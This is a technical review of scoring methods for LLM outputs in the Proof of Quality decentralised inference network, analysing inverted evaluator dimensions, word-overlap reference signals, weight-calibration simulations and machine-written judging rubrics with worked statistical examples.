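| **Default weights** | 30% | **0.513** | **0.682** |
| More weight on the priors | | 0.502 | 0.613 |
| Without structure | 38% | 0.457 | 0.619 |
| Equal weights | 33% | 0.447 | 0.643 |
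| Without the priors | 40% | 0.341 | 0.543 |

The Pearson correlation fell almost steadily as the inverted pair's share of the weight rose. Equal weighting did worse than the default weights because it shifted weight from semantic quality to the inverted pair. Dawes's case for equal weights requires that a higher score on every dimension indicate better quality, but two of the six dimensions here were inverted.

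Removing alignment alone raised the correlation by 0.164, and removing evaluator agreement alone raised it by 0.113, so neither dimension was a useful suppressor at the default weights.

Removing the priors gave the worst result, even though they contain no information about the individual answer. One reason is that the inverted pair then makes up 40 per cent of the remaining composite. The threshold from the previous section leads to the same explanation. A new dimension helps if its correlation with the target exceeds rc, where r is the composite's correlation with the target and c is the dimension's correlation with the composite. Without the priors, r is only 0.341. The model prior correlated at 0.280 with the reference signal on the 300 answers tested in *PoQ-Judge*, the June paper, so it would help unless c were above 0.82. If r were 0.75, it would help only if c were below about 0.37.

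Quality was also unusually easy to predict from the priors because the five models differed so much. In the January paper, the average word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.54 for Llama 3.2 and 0.52 for Gemma 2, but only 0.13 to 0.21 for the other three. Combining these averages with the overall spread reported in June suggests that a score based only on which model wrote the answer could reach a correlation of about 0.61, higher than the default composite's, without reading the answer. Such a score would be a poor basis for payment, though, because an operator who secretly swapped in a cheaper model would keep the prior of the promised model, and Proof of Quality was meant to catch this fraud.

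So the harm from removing the priors doesn't show that a good composite needs them. The obvious test would be to remove both the priors and the inverted dimensions, but the study doesn't include that variant.

After removing the inverted pair, Tian and colleagues scaled up the remaining weights to add to 1, which raised the weight of semantic quality from 0.25 to 0.36 and that of structure from 0.20 to 0.29. Dividing every weight by 0.7 multiplies every composite score by the same number, which can't change either kind of correlation, so the whole improvement comes from the pruning. Scaling does affect payments, because without it no answer could score above 0.7 and more answers would fall below the penalty threshold.

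### All of the gain was on question answering

The pooled figures combine two very different tasks. The next table separates them and adds the January results for the evaluators. All figures are Pearson correlations.

| Score | Question answering | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Default composite | 0.742 | 0.443 |
| Pruned composite | 0.893 | 0.438 |
| Semantic quality only | 0.863 | 0.433 |
| Best single evaluator on that task | 0.877 | 0.576 |
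| Median of the evaluators | 0.865 | 0.542 |
| Mean of the evaluators | 0.742 | 0.514 |

Pruning raised the correlation from 0.742 to 0.893 on question answering but lowered it slightly on summarisation, from 0.443 to 0.438. The two removed dimensions correlated negatively with the reference signal on question answering. On summarisation their correlation was weak but positive, so removing them made almost no difference.

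The pruned composite is also a poor scorer of summaries. Its correlation of 0.438 is well below that of the best single evaluator, and below even that of the plain mean of all five, which includes the inverted one. A likely reason is the choice of model for semantic quality. The January paper tested three similarity models, and the one that matches the March dimension was the weakest on summaries, at 0.433 compared with 0.519 and 0.576. Replacing that model might have helped summarisation more than any change to the weights, but nobody has reported trying this.

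Even on questions, the benefit of several dimensions was small. The pruned composite had a higher Pearson correlation than semantic quality alone, but their Spearman correlations were 0.795 and 0.796 respectively, so structure and the priors did not improve the ranking of answers. They helped a little on summaries, where the Spearman correlation was 0.408 for the pruned composite and 0.357 for semantic quality alone.

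The correlation rose by 0.247 over all the answers, but by only 0.151 on questions and not at all on summaries. The pooled gain can exceed the gain on either task because a pooled correlation also depends on how the two tasks' scores compare in level and spread. This difference between tasks matters to a network that pays for both on one scale, but not to someone choosing between answers to the same question.

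A copying error is another possibility. The default composite's Pearson and Spearman correlations on questions are 0.742 and 0.720. The January paper has the same two numbers in its row for the plain mean of the evaluators, where 0.742 is also the Pearson correlation on questions but 0.720 is the Spearman correlation over all answers. This may be a coincidence, but if someone copied them into the wrong table, we don't know how much pruning helped on questions.

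### How pooling hides a change of direction

A dimension can correlate positively with quality on one task and negatively on another, and a pooled correlation can hide this. Suppose three answers to questions have true qualities of 1, 5 and 9 and alignment scores of 8, 5 and 2, while three summaries have qualities of 3, 4 and 5 and alignment scores of 4, 5 and 6. The correlation between alignment and quality is −1 for the questions, +1 for the summaries and −0.83 for all six together. Someone who looked only at the pooled figure would conclude that higher alignment scores meant lower quality on both tasks.

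The questions dominate because their scores are more spread out. With two tasks of equal size, the pooled covariance is the average of the covariances within each task, plus a quarter of the product of the gaps between the tasks' means on the two measures. In this example both tasks have an average alignment score of 5, so the second term is zero and only the spreads matter. In real data, the gaps matter too. If summaries got higher alignment scores and lower word overlap than answers to questions, that would lower the pooled correlation even if alignment worked perfectly within each task.

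Evaluator agreement had a Spearman correlation of −0.401 on questions and +0.239 on summaries. Its correlation over all the answers was 0.008, which misleadingly makes it look like harmless noise.

The March study proposes three remedies: checking each dimension against a reference signal, using separate weights for each task, and gating dimensions by their performance on recent answers. It tests only permanent removal. Separate weights are the natural next thing to try because both dimensions changed direction between tasks, although their correlations on summaries are so weak that keeping them for that task would gain little.

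### Why evaluator agreement ran backwards

Evaluator agreement can fall as answer quality rises, even when most of the evaluators are good. Suppose two evaluators each score a poor answer 2, a fair one 5 and a good one 9, while a third, whose scores are inverted, gives them 3, 2 and 1. The three evaluators then agree most on the poor answer and least on the good one.

| | Poor answer | Fair answer | Good answer |
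|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Evaluator 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Evaluator 3 (inverted) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Mean | 2.3 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| Median | 2 | 5 | 9 |

All three evaluators give the poor answer a low score. As answers improve, the two good evaluators score them higher and the inverted one scores them lower, so disagreement grows with quality. A dimension that rewards agreement therefore gives its best score to the worst answer.

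The real data fit this explanation. The inverted evaluator in the January paper is DeBERTa, a natural language inference model. Its correlation with the reference signal was −0.635 on questions and +0.071 on summaries. Evaluator agreement was inverted on questions but not on summaries, as we would expect if DeBERTa were the cause. Tian and colleagues mention inverted evaluators as a possible cause, but they don't recompute the agreement scores without DeBERTa, which would be a simple test.

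DeBERTa may also have caused the trouble with query-output alignment, since that dimension uses a natural language inference model too and its correlations on the two tasks are close to DeBERTa's. If so, one bad model was behind both of the composite's faults. It affected the score both directly and through the disagreement it caused, and these two routes together accounted for 30 per cent of the weight.

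Even without the inverted evaluator, agreement might not be a good dimension. Evaluators can agree that an answer is terrible, so their agreement can make us more confident in a score but doesn't mean the score should be high. It makes more sense to use agreement to decide which answers need a closer look than to add it to the total.

The example also shows why the median did so well. The inverted evaluator has no effect on the median, but it pulls the mean towards its own score. In the January paper, the mean of the five evaluators correlated at 0.581 with the reference signal and the median at 0.748. The median only works while the bad evaluators are a minority. When the researchers made 80 per cent of the evaluators inflate their scores, operators' pay rose by 39 per cent under the mean and 45 per cent under the median.

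### How much the 0.760 is worth

The study gives much stronger evidence that the inverted dimensions did serious damage than that the pruned composite is the best scorer. With 2,000 answers, the standard error of a correlation near 0.76 is about 0.009. The rise from 0.513 to 0.760 is far larger than that, but the gap between 0.760 and the best evaluator's 0.754 is smaller than one standard error. Some of the error cancels out because both scores are computed on the same answers, but even if the scores correlated at 0.95 with each other, the gap would be only about 1.3 times its own standard error. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since the answers come from only 400 prompts and five models and are not independent. On the Spearman correlation, the best evaluator is slightly ahead, at 0.806 to the composite's 0.800.

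Tian and colleagues also chose which dimensions to remove using the same answers they then used to score the result, which tends to raise its score. With so few variants, this bias can't explain a gain of 0.247, but it could easily explain one of 0.006. The comparison isn't entirely unfair, because the best evaluator was also picked from five after the fact. A fair test would make both choices on one set of answers and compare the scores on another.

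The June paper offers a partial check. On 300 answers held out from the training of new judges, alignment and evaluator agreement again correlated negatively with the reference signal, at −0.293 and −0.209. These answers may well be part of the original collection, since they come from the same five models and two tasks, and the June paper's training, validation and test sets add up to 2,000.

An earlier run gives more reason for caution, because it shows that being inverted was not a fixed property of an evaluator. *Design and Evaluation of Cost-Aware PoQ for Decentralized LLM Inference* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, December 2025) used the same five answering models and the same two datasets. DeBERTa's correlation with word overlap was then practically zero, at about −0.04, and another evaluator, MiniLM, was inverted at about −0.24. A month later, MiniLM correlated at +0.392 and DeBERTa at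 −0.487. The team had changed how the models generated their answers and how it rescaled the evaluators' scores, and either change could be responsible. Someone who had pruned on the December results would have removed MiniLM and kept DeBERTa.

### The reference signal

The March study never names its reference signal. It says only that such signals can include human annotations or strong judges' verdicts, and one table caption still contains the instruction "Fill in concrete counts/models to match your run logs." But the June paper says it follows the earlier work in using token-level F1, and the match with the January figures confirms this.

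F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and a reference answer. Precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference answer, recall is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the answer, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). F1 doesn't measure whether an answer is right, so a wrong answer can score higher than a correct one. Suppose the question is who wrote *Middlemarch* and the reference answer is "George Eliot". The wrong answer "George Orwell" has a precision and a recall of ½, so its F1 is 0.50. The correct answer "The novel Middlemarch was written by George Eliot" has seven words, not counting "the", which the method ignores. Its precision is 2/7 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is only 0.44.

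Alignment may therefore have looked inverted on questions partly because F1 gives full sentences lower scores, while a natural language inference model could reasonably score them above bare phrases. But some evidence suggests that DeBERTa was a poor evaluator even apart from this problem with F1. In December, the team also had GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, grade a sample of up to 300 answers, and DeBERTa's correlation with those grades was only 0.03.

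The December grades also show that results depend heavily on the reference signal. The best evaluator correlated at 0.66 with word overlap but at only 0.29 with the GPT grades. Two of the answering models, Phi-3 and Qwen2, averaged below 1.7 out of 10 on word overlap but between 7.6 and 8.6 from GPT-4o-mini. TinyLlama scored higher than both on word overlap (2.1) but lower than both on the GPT grades (7.4). A network would therefore reward different operators depending on which signal it used to set payments.

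GPT-4o-mini may be too generous. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared word overlap with human judgement on four other short-answer question datasets. People marked 1,288 answers as correct or incorrect. When a word-overlap score (F1) of at least 0.5 counted as correct, the average correlation with the human verdicts was 0.40, and other cut-offs gave between 0.24 and 0.45. The best language-model judge reached 0.85. Word overlap is probably an even worse guide for summaries, since two good summaries can use very different words, and Tian's team concedes this in its January and June papers.

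Semantic quality and the reference signal also compare the answer with the same reference answer. If that reference is wrong or incomplete, both will penalise a better answer, and the shared error will count in semantic quality's favour. Some of the 0.733 correlation therefore comes from the shared reference rather than from how well either measure tracks quality. The overlap favours the similarity models over dimensions such as structure, which don't use the reference answer. It also favours pruning, which gives semantic quality a larger share of the composite.

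A live network has no reference answers, because nobody would pay for an answer they already had. *PoQ-Judge* acknowledges this and lists semantic quality, alignment and evaluator agreement as the dimensions that need a reference answer. That would leave only structure and the two priors, which carry 45 per cent of the default weight. To fill this gap, the June paper trains judges that work without one.

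Everyone who wrote the four papers by Tian's team works for DGrid AI, which sells access to AI models and is developing Proof of Quality for its own network. They have an interest in showing that a composite can work, so the narrow win of 0.760 over 0.754 deserves more suspicion than their report that their own default weights failed. *DGrid's AI Routing Experiment*, an analysis by the blockchain security company CertiK with figures from July 2026, notes that DGrid has published its code and data, so others can check the results. But CertiK found no public figures on how many live requests Proof of Quality checks, how often it raises a false alarm, or how often its scores change which provider gets a request.

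## A simulation of weights learned during operation

After pruning, the March composite still had two problems. Its best dimension, semantic quality, needs a reference answer, which a live network doesn't have. Its weights were also fixed, although two dimensions changed direction between tasks. To address these problems, Tian's team trained small models to grade answers without a reference and simulated a network that adjusts its weights as it runs, in *PoQ-Judge* (June 2026). The best trained judge agreed with the reference signal more closely than any composite did, but no method of adjusting the weights raised the simulated reward.

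### A judge that needs no reference answer

The judges learned first from 45,000 answers graded by GPT-4 and then from 1,400 of the network's own answers graded by GPT-4o-mini. The team tested them on 300 other outputs, half of them answers to questions and half summaries, again using word overlap as the reference signal.

| Score | Pearson | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained DeBERTa judge | 0.747 | 0.663 to 0.816 |
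| Trained MiniLM judge | 0.676 | 0.567 to 0.771 |
| Best evaluator that uses a reference answer | 0.647 | 0.578 to 0.711 |
| Composite without reference-based dimensions | 0.645 | 0.562 to 0.718 |
| Composite with all dimensions | 0.380 | 0.277 to 0.482 |
| Original DeBERTa evaluator | −0.363 | −0.480 to −0.237 |

The original DeBERTa evaluator was again inverted, with its whole interval below zero. The architecture does not explain the inversion, because the best judge belongs to the same model family. That judge was trained to predict grades, while the original was trained on natural language inference.

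Both composites were meant to include the new judge. Leaving out the reference-based dimensions removed two inverted ones, alignment and evaluator agreement, but also semantic quality, which correlated at 0.647. The composite's correlation still improved from 0.380 to 0.645. It remained 0.10 below the judge's own, probably in part because the composite kept another inverted dimension, query relevance, at −0.364. Tian's team didn't test the composite without query relevance. The team emphasises that the composite matches the best evaluator that uses a reference answer, but a network could use the judge alone.

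The judge's own correlation with word overlap depends heavily on the task. It was 0.830 on questions but only 0.199 on summaries, where word overlap is a poor measure of quality.

### Three ways to adjust the weights

Each round of the simulation draws one of the 2,000 stored answers at random, picks three evaluators, combines their stored scores into a consensus and calculates the payments. The weighting method then compares the dimension scores with a more trusted score. In most rounds the only such score is the consensus, but in a small share of rounds the method also gets an anchor, a score based on the reference answer.

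The *moving-average* method keeps a running agreement rate for each dimension. A round counts as 1 if the dimension's score is within a set distance of the comparison score and as 0 otherwise, and the rate moves a small fraction of the way towards that value. With a fraction of 0.1, a rate of 0.80 rises to 0.82 after an agreement and falls to 0.72 after a disagreement. Dimensions with higher rates get more weight. But scores can be close without rising and falling together. If the consensus scores for three answers are 4, 5 and 6, and a dimension scores them 6, 5 and 4, a tolerance of 2.5 points counts every round as agreement even though the dimension ranks the answers in reverse order.

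The *bandit* method takes its name from slot machines. A gambler has to balance playing the machine that has paid best so far against trying others that might pay more. Here each dimension is a machine, and its payout is its correlation with the anchors over a window of recent rounds. A correlation can reveal inversion only with enough anchors. If 5 per cent of rounds have an anchor, a window of 100 rounds contains about five, which is far too few.

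The *gradient* method changes the weights to reduce the squared error between the composite S and the anchor A. Because the composite is divided by the sum of the weights, W, the slope of the squared error with respect to the weight of a dimension with score z is 2(S − A)(z − S)/W. If S is 6 and A is 3, the composite is too high, so dimensions that scored above 6 lose weight and those that scored below 6 gain it. If a weight leaves the allowed range, a step called projection moves it back to the nearest limit.

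The team also added gating to the moving average. If a dimension's agreement rate stays below a threshold for long enough, the dimension drops out of the composite until the rate recovers. Some dimensions, such as structure quality, are exempt.

With anchors in 5 per cent of 5,000 rounds, the gradient method had about 250 anchors for nine weights. That is about 28 per weight, more than the 15 to 20 cases per variable that Dawes recommends. *JudgeProfile* (2026) refitted the weights of many attributes to reference labels, and its gains levelled off after 128 to 256 labels. A shortage of anchors is therefore unlikely to be the gradient method's main problem.

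### The learned weights

All nine weights started at 1. The table shows their final values under the gradient method and, where the team reports it, each dimension's correlation on the 300 test answers.

| Dimension | Correlation | Final weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic quality | 0.647 | 4.719 | 61% |
| Query relevance | −0.364 | 0.601 | 8% |
| Trained judge | 0.747 | 0.601 | 8% |
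| Multi-output consistency | | 0.601 | 8% |
| Cost-efficiency prior | | 0.477 | 6% |
| Query-output alignment | −0.293 | 0.370 | 5% |
| Evaluator agreement | −0.209 | 0.250 | 3% |
| Structure quality | 0.368 | 0.053 | 1% |
| Model prior | 0.280 | 0.010 | 0.1% |

The three weights of 0.601 are suspicious because the dimensions measure different things. Their weights should not match to three decimals unless all three dimensions returned the same constant score. Tian's team acknowledges that the judge dimension returns a default score when no model is loaded, but only when discussing another experiment. If the judge also returned a default score here, the gradient method could not have learned to give weight to the best dimension.

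The method instead gave 61 per cent of the weight to semantic quality. This was the best working dimension, but a live network can't compute it and so couldn't use the weights.

The gradient method only partly recovered the March pruning, although Tian's team says that it did so automatically. It cut the combined weight of alignment and evaluator agreement from 22 to 8 per cent, but both kept more weight than structure quality and the model prior, which correlate positively with the reference signal.

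Weights that can't go below zero can prune an inverted dimension, by falling to zero, but can't reverse it. This limit usually matters little, because most of the benefit comes from removing the dimension, as in the earlier worked cases. It is also a sensible precaution here, because a negative alignment weight learned mainly from questions would make the summary scores worse.

### Why structure quality lost its weight

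Tian's team suggests that semantic quality already covered what structure quality measures. By the rule ρ > rc, this would require the two to correlate at more than about 0.57 (0.368 / 0.647). The team doesn't report that correlation. But in March, adding structure and the priors to semantic quality raised the score's correlation from 0.733 to 0.760, so the additions weren't entirely redundant.

Another likely reason is that the gradient method minimises squared error, which depends on more than correlation. *Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (2026) decomposes mean squared error into the sum of the squared gap between the two means, the squared gap between the two standard deviations, and 2σ₁σ₂(1 − r), where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations and r is the correlation. A dimension can correlate perfectly with quality and still have a large error if its scores are too high.

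| | Poor answer | Fair answer | Good answer | Correlation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 1 | 3 | 5 | | |
| Structure | 8 | 9 | 10 | +1 | 36.7 |
| Inverted dimension | 4 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 6.0 |
| Best mix of the two | 4.4 | 3.6 | 2.8 | −1 | 5.6 |

In this invented example, the weights that add to 1 and minimise squared error give 90 per cent to the inverted dimension, so the composite ranks the answers backwards. Something similar could have happened in the simulation, because the reference signal averaged only 3.15 out of 10, while a check of length, format and repetition probably gives most competent answers a high score. A designer can avoid this by putting the dimensions and the anchors on a common scale before fitting the weights, or by adding a constant to the composite to offset the difference in level.

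### Why the reward did not rise

The team judged the methods by the average reward that operators earned per round.

| Method | Rounds with an anchor | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration (equal weights) | | **0.5326** |
| Moving average | 0% | 0.5233 |
| Moving average | 1% | 0.5232 |
| Moving average | 5% | 0.5225 |
| Moving average with gating | 5% | 0.5225 |
| Moving average | 10% | 0.5199 |
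| Bandit | 5% | 0.5222 |
| Gradient | 5% | **0.5186** |

Every method lowered the reward, and the gradient method lowered it most. In the January simulation, operators' rewards had a standard deviation of 0.159. If the spread is the same here, each average has a standard error of about 0.002, so the gradient method's reduction of 0.014 is probably not due to chance. Gating made no difference to four decimal places, which suggests that it never switched a dimension off.

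Tian's team explains that the rewards depend on the evaluators' consensus, not on the reference signal. Moving the composite towards the anchors can move it away from the consensus, so the reward can fall even as the scores become more accurate.

The payment rules that the simulation reuses from January make the problem worse. Because an operator's pay rises with the consensus score, the average reward depends largely on how generous the scores are. Suppose three answers deserve 2, 5 and 8. A scorer that gives each of them 7 will produce a higher average reward than one that scores them correctly, even though it can't tell them apart. Matching scores to anchors that average 3.15 could therefore lower the reward simply by making the scores less generous. In January, Tian and colleagues had described the higher rewards from inflated scores as "payout inflation", not better quality.

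The moving-average results are harder to explain. All nine weights in those runs reached the upper limit of 5, which gives the same composite as nine weights of 1. The reward still fell by about 0.01, roughly three times the standard error of the difference between two independent runs. The weights may have contributed to the drop while they were still changing, but something else in the simulation may also have differed.

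To tell whether calibrating the weights worked, we would need the recalibrated composite's correlation with the reference signal on new answers. Tian's team says the gradient method improved this agreement but gives no figure. The fall in reward is not evidence against calibration, because the weights were not fitted to reward.

### Calibrating a scorer against its own consensus

Many scorers have no anchors, so their designers can only check whether the evaluators agree. An evaluator's own score is part of the consensus, which makes the evaluator look closer to the others than it is. With three evaluators and a plain mean, its distance from the consensus is two-thirds of its distance from the average of the other two. In the December simulation by Tian and colleagues, an evaluator that correlated at −0.24 with the reference signal earned 0.834 per job, almost as much as the best evaluator's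 0.856, because it was cheap to run and its scores stayed near the average. They took this as a sign that the network rewards diversity, but the payment formula contains no such reward.

Agreement among evaluators also can't show whether their scores are reversed. Reversing every evaluator's scores leaves the correlations among them unchanged, so a mostly correct panel can have the same correlations as a mostly inverted one. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) therefore assumes that judges are not reversed. If a judge also treats all the models it grades alike, its pass-or-fail scores are enough to rank them correctly. But the paper proves that with three or more score levels, even unlimited data can leave the true ranking undetermined.

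Consensus can still help when most evaluators are good. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of ratings, without human labels. Across 100 random panels of five language-model judges, this raised the average Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.543 for the plain mean to 0.568 on 1,600 news summaries, and from 0.703 to 0.729 on 360 dialogue responses. Dropping the judge that agreed least with the others also raised the correlations, to 0.562 and 0.710.

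These gains depend on conditions that the Proof of Quality evaluators didn't meet. Ahn's model requires every judge to have positive reliability, so it can reduce an inverted judge's influence almost to nothing but can't reverse it. It also assumes that the judges' errors are independent once we know an answer's quality. Ahn warns that the result inherits any bias all the judges share, and *Who can we trust?* (2026) cautions that such biases can remain even when agreement improves.

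Bittensor, a live network, also pays evaluators for closeness to a consensus. The consensus is a median weighted by stake, the number of the network's tokens that back each evaluator. In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) analysed records from the network's 64 markets up to February 2025. Operators' rewards correlated at about 0.5 to 0.8 with their stake but only 0.1 to 0.3 with their performance scores. Those scores reflect agreement among evaluators, so even a strong correlation wouldn't show that the network paid for good answers. In the median market, the richest 1 per cent of wallets held 90 per cent of the stake, so a few participants could largely determine the consensus. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI, and have an interest in the comparison.

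Anchors check a scorer against information from outside the consensus. Running the network for more rounds can't provide this check. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses human feedback to set a language-model judge's weight separately for each pair of models being compared. In its simulations, the average weight approached 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for an uninformative one.

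### When cheap checks beat full evaluation

Tian's team also simulated a *cascade*, which saves money by stopping the evaluation early. It starts with structure quality and the two priors, which cost almost nothing. If the result is unclear, it continues to the trained judge and query relevance, and then to the remaining dimensions. A result counts as clear when the score is far from the midpoint and the dimensions agree.

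With the smallest budget, every answer stopped after the cheap checks. The score's correlation with the reference signal was 0.509, and scoring cost 73 per cent less than full evaluation. With larger budgets, 84 per cent of the answers went through all the layers, and the correlation fell to 0.472, as we would expect if the extra layers added inverted dimensions. The correlation might be even lower if every answer were fully evaluated, because the other 16 per cent still stopped after the cheap checks.

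However, the judge layer didn't work. Tian's team says it returned a default score because the trained model wasn't properly loaded, and scoring didn't stop at that layer for any answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that lightweight checks beat a working judge, which reached 0.747 on its own in the earlier test. Also, two of the three lightweight checks are the priors, which can't catch an operator who secretly uses a cheaper model.

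### What replaying stored answers can show

A simulation on stored answers is a good way to compare scoring rules, because researchers can apply different weights to the same answers and see how the scores and payments change without rerunning the language models. Such a simulation is enough to show that a composite contains an inverted dimension or that a payment rule rewards generous scoring.

The simulation is a weak test of learning during operation. The main reason to update weights continuously is that the questions, models and evaluators may change, but the simulation draws at random from the same 2,000 answers throughout, so there is no lasting change to adapt to. Each answer appears two or three times on average, and a single regression on the anchors might have worked just as well. To test adaptation, the team could have started with questions and switched to summaries halfway through,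 since alignment and evaluator agreement change direction between those tasks.

Because the answers are stored, the simulation also can't show how people would respond to incentives. Operators might write longer answers if the new weights favoured length, and evaluators might give whatever scores they expected to match the consensus. If operators could recognise the anchor questions, they could run a good model on those and a cheap one on the rest. Studying these reactions requires a live trial with real payments. In the related case where a score serves as a training reward, it requires an experiment that trains a model on that score.

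## Experiments with machine-written criteria

The Proof of Quality composites had at most nine dimensions, which their designers chose by hand. A rubric can have 20 or more criteria, and a language model often writes a new list for every question, so nobody checks each criterion before using it. Some criteria may be inverted, and many will overlap.

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, measured how well such lists work. They gave a judge pairs of answers and counted how often it preferred the better one, first without a rubric and then with rubrics written by several methods, including their own, Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD). In a separate test, they used the scores as training rewards.

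The team used two sets of answer pairs. The first was 350 pairs from JudgeBench on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, with both answers in each pair written by GPT-4o. The second, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), contains 10,200 pairs in which people chose the answer they preferred. The judges were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, and each wrote its own criteria. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

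| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the question alone | **42.9** | 55.2 | **41.5** | 56.7 |
| Written with sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| RRD, weights chosen by the model | 72.4 | 72.6 | 63.5 | 69.7 |
| RRD, whitened weights | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

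Criteria written from the question alone did worse than no rubric in all four columns. Showing the writer sample answers helped GPT-4o a great deal on JudgeBench, but in the other three columns the judge still scored 1 to 2.4 points lower than it did without a rubric. RRD beat the no-rubric judge in all four columns.

### Inverted criteria or ties?

Results of 42.9 and 41.5 per cent are below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, which suggests inverted criteria, but ties could also explain them. A judge without a rubric names a winner, whereas a rubric can give both answers the same score. If ties count as errors, even a harmless rubric can fall below 50 per cent.

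Shen and colleagues don't state how they scored ties in the experiments. Their definition requires the preferred answer to score strictly higher, and their proof of an error bound counts a tie as an error. The published figures suggest that they also counted ties as errors in the experiments. Half credit for ties would often produce totals such as 240.5 out of 350 pairs, but all eight JudgeBench results for RRD with equal weights correspond to whole numbers of pairs. If half credit made whole and half totals equally likely, the chance of getting eight whole totals would be 1 in 256.

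Ties are also likely to be common. The first lists had about seven criteria. If each answer has an even chance of passing each of seven independent criteria, two answers will tie 21 per cent of the time. If a quarter of the JudgeBench pairs tied, giving half credit for ties would raise GPT-4o's score from 42.9 per cent to 55.4, very close to the 55.6 it scored without a rubric. The experiment therefore shows that these rubrics often failed to identify the better answer, but not that their criteria favoured the worse one.

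Ties may also explain some even lower results. *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 32.3 per cent on JudgeBench when the small model Qwen2.5-7B wrote criteria from the question alone and then applied them. It seems very unlikely that a model would write so many inverted criteria by accident, but a small model that answers "yes" to most criteria would produce many ties.

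The same problem makes the lower rows of the table look better than they are, because longer lists and unequal weights produce fewer ties. With 20 criteria in the same calculation, 12.5 per cent of pairs tie. Breaking those ties at random would add about 6 points, more than the 3.3 points that whitened weights added for GPT-4o on JudgeBench.

### How RRD builds a rubric

RRD first shows a language model the question and eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model then writes an initial list of criteria. If more than two of the eight answers pass a criterion, it counts as too broad, and the model proposes two narrower ones.

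In a JudgeBench question about malicious prosecution, for instance, an early criterion is whether the answer avoids overgeneralising about character evidence, which almost any careful answer would do. A later criterion is whether the answer identifies the exception that such evidence is admissible when character is an essential element of the claim. The later criterion is more useful because the correct answer depends on that exception.

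Two filters check the proposals. The misalignment filter drops a criterion if it favours answers from Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model, over answers from GPT-4o. The redundancy filter drops a criterion if a language model judges that an existing one already covers at least 70 per cent of its meaning, and a similar check rejects criteria that contradict existing ones. The process repeats until the filters have rejected 15 proposals, by which time the list has grown to about 20 criteria. RRD then sets the weights.

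### The error bound

Shen and colleagues justify these steps with a bound on how often the judge picks the wrong answer. Suppose that a criterion's verdict on a pair is 1 if it favours the better answer, −1 if it favours the worse one and 0 if it favours neither. The criterion's edge is its average verdict. Let μ be the vector of edges, w the weights, and Σ the covariance matrix of the noise, meaning the part of the verdicts that the true preference doesn't explain. Then

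P(error) ≤ exp(−(wᵀμ)² / (2wᵀΣw))

This fraction has the same form as the square of the earlier formula for a composite's agreement with the target, with edges in place of correlations. A larger total edge lowers the bound, and overlapping noise raises it.

To see how much each matters, suppose a criterion favours the better answer in 40 per cent of pairs, the worse one in 20 per cent and neither in the rest, giving it an edge of 0.2. The table shows the error rate for several rubrics that weight such criteria equally, assuming total scores follow a bell curve.

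| Rubric | Wrong choices |
|---|---|
| 20 criteria with independent noise | 12% |
| 20 criteria whose noise correlates at 0.3 | 32% |
| 20 independent criteria, 4 of them inverted | 24% |
| The same rubric without the 4 inverted criteria | 14% |

For the rubric in the first row, the bound guarantees only that the error rate is at most 49 per cent, so it is much too loose to predict accuracy. It is more useful as a guide to what improves accuracy. With noise that correlates at 0.3, no number of additional criteria of the same kind would bring the error rate below about 31 per cent.

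The bound assumes that every criterion has a positive edge. The proof requires only that the weighted total of the edges be positive, so a rubric can contain a few inverted criteria and still meet that condition. But the formula squares the total, so it gives the same value whether the total is positive or negative. If all 20 independent criteria were inverted, the formula would still give 49 per cent, although the judge would be wrong about 88 per cent of the time.

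### Why whitened weights can't see direction

The best weights would be proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, but estimating the edges requires pairs with known preferences. RRD instead uses Σ^(−½)**1**, where **1** is a vector of ones. This formula *whitens* the criterion scores, converting them into uncorrelated variables with equal spread, and gives each new variable the same weight. It requires only the correlations among the criteria, which researchers can estimate from unlabelled answers.

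Whitening gives overlapping criteria less weight. If two of three criteria correlate at 0.9 with each other and the third is unrelated to both, equal weights give the overlapping pair 67 per cent of the total. Whitened weights reduce its share to 59 per cent.

Whitening can make a composite score worse when one criterion is inverted. Suppose two good criteria correlate at 0.5 with each other, and an inverted third criterion correlates at −0.5 with both. Whitening gives the good criteria 29 per cent of the weight each and the inverted one 41 per cent, because a criterion that disagrees with the others appears to add new information. If the good criteria correlate at 0.6 with the target and the inverted one at −0.6, the composite's correlation with the target is 0.42 under equal weights and 0.24 under whitened weights. Dropping the inverted criterion would raise it to 0.69.

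Whitened weights are provably the safest choice when the edges are unknown, but the proof assumes that no edge is negative after whitening. RRD therefore depends on its misalignment filter to remove inverted criteria before it sets the weights.

### What the misalignment filter assumes

The filter treats GPT-4o's answer as better than the weak model's. When the weak model actually did better, perhaps because it was briefer or admitted that it didn't know, the filter drops criteria that reward its answer and keeps those that favor GPT-4o's. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that people may prefer caution, brevity, calibrated uncertainty or a refusal when the stronger model gives something else. They advise switching the filter off in areas where this happens, or comparing several strong models.

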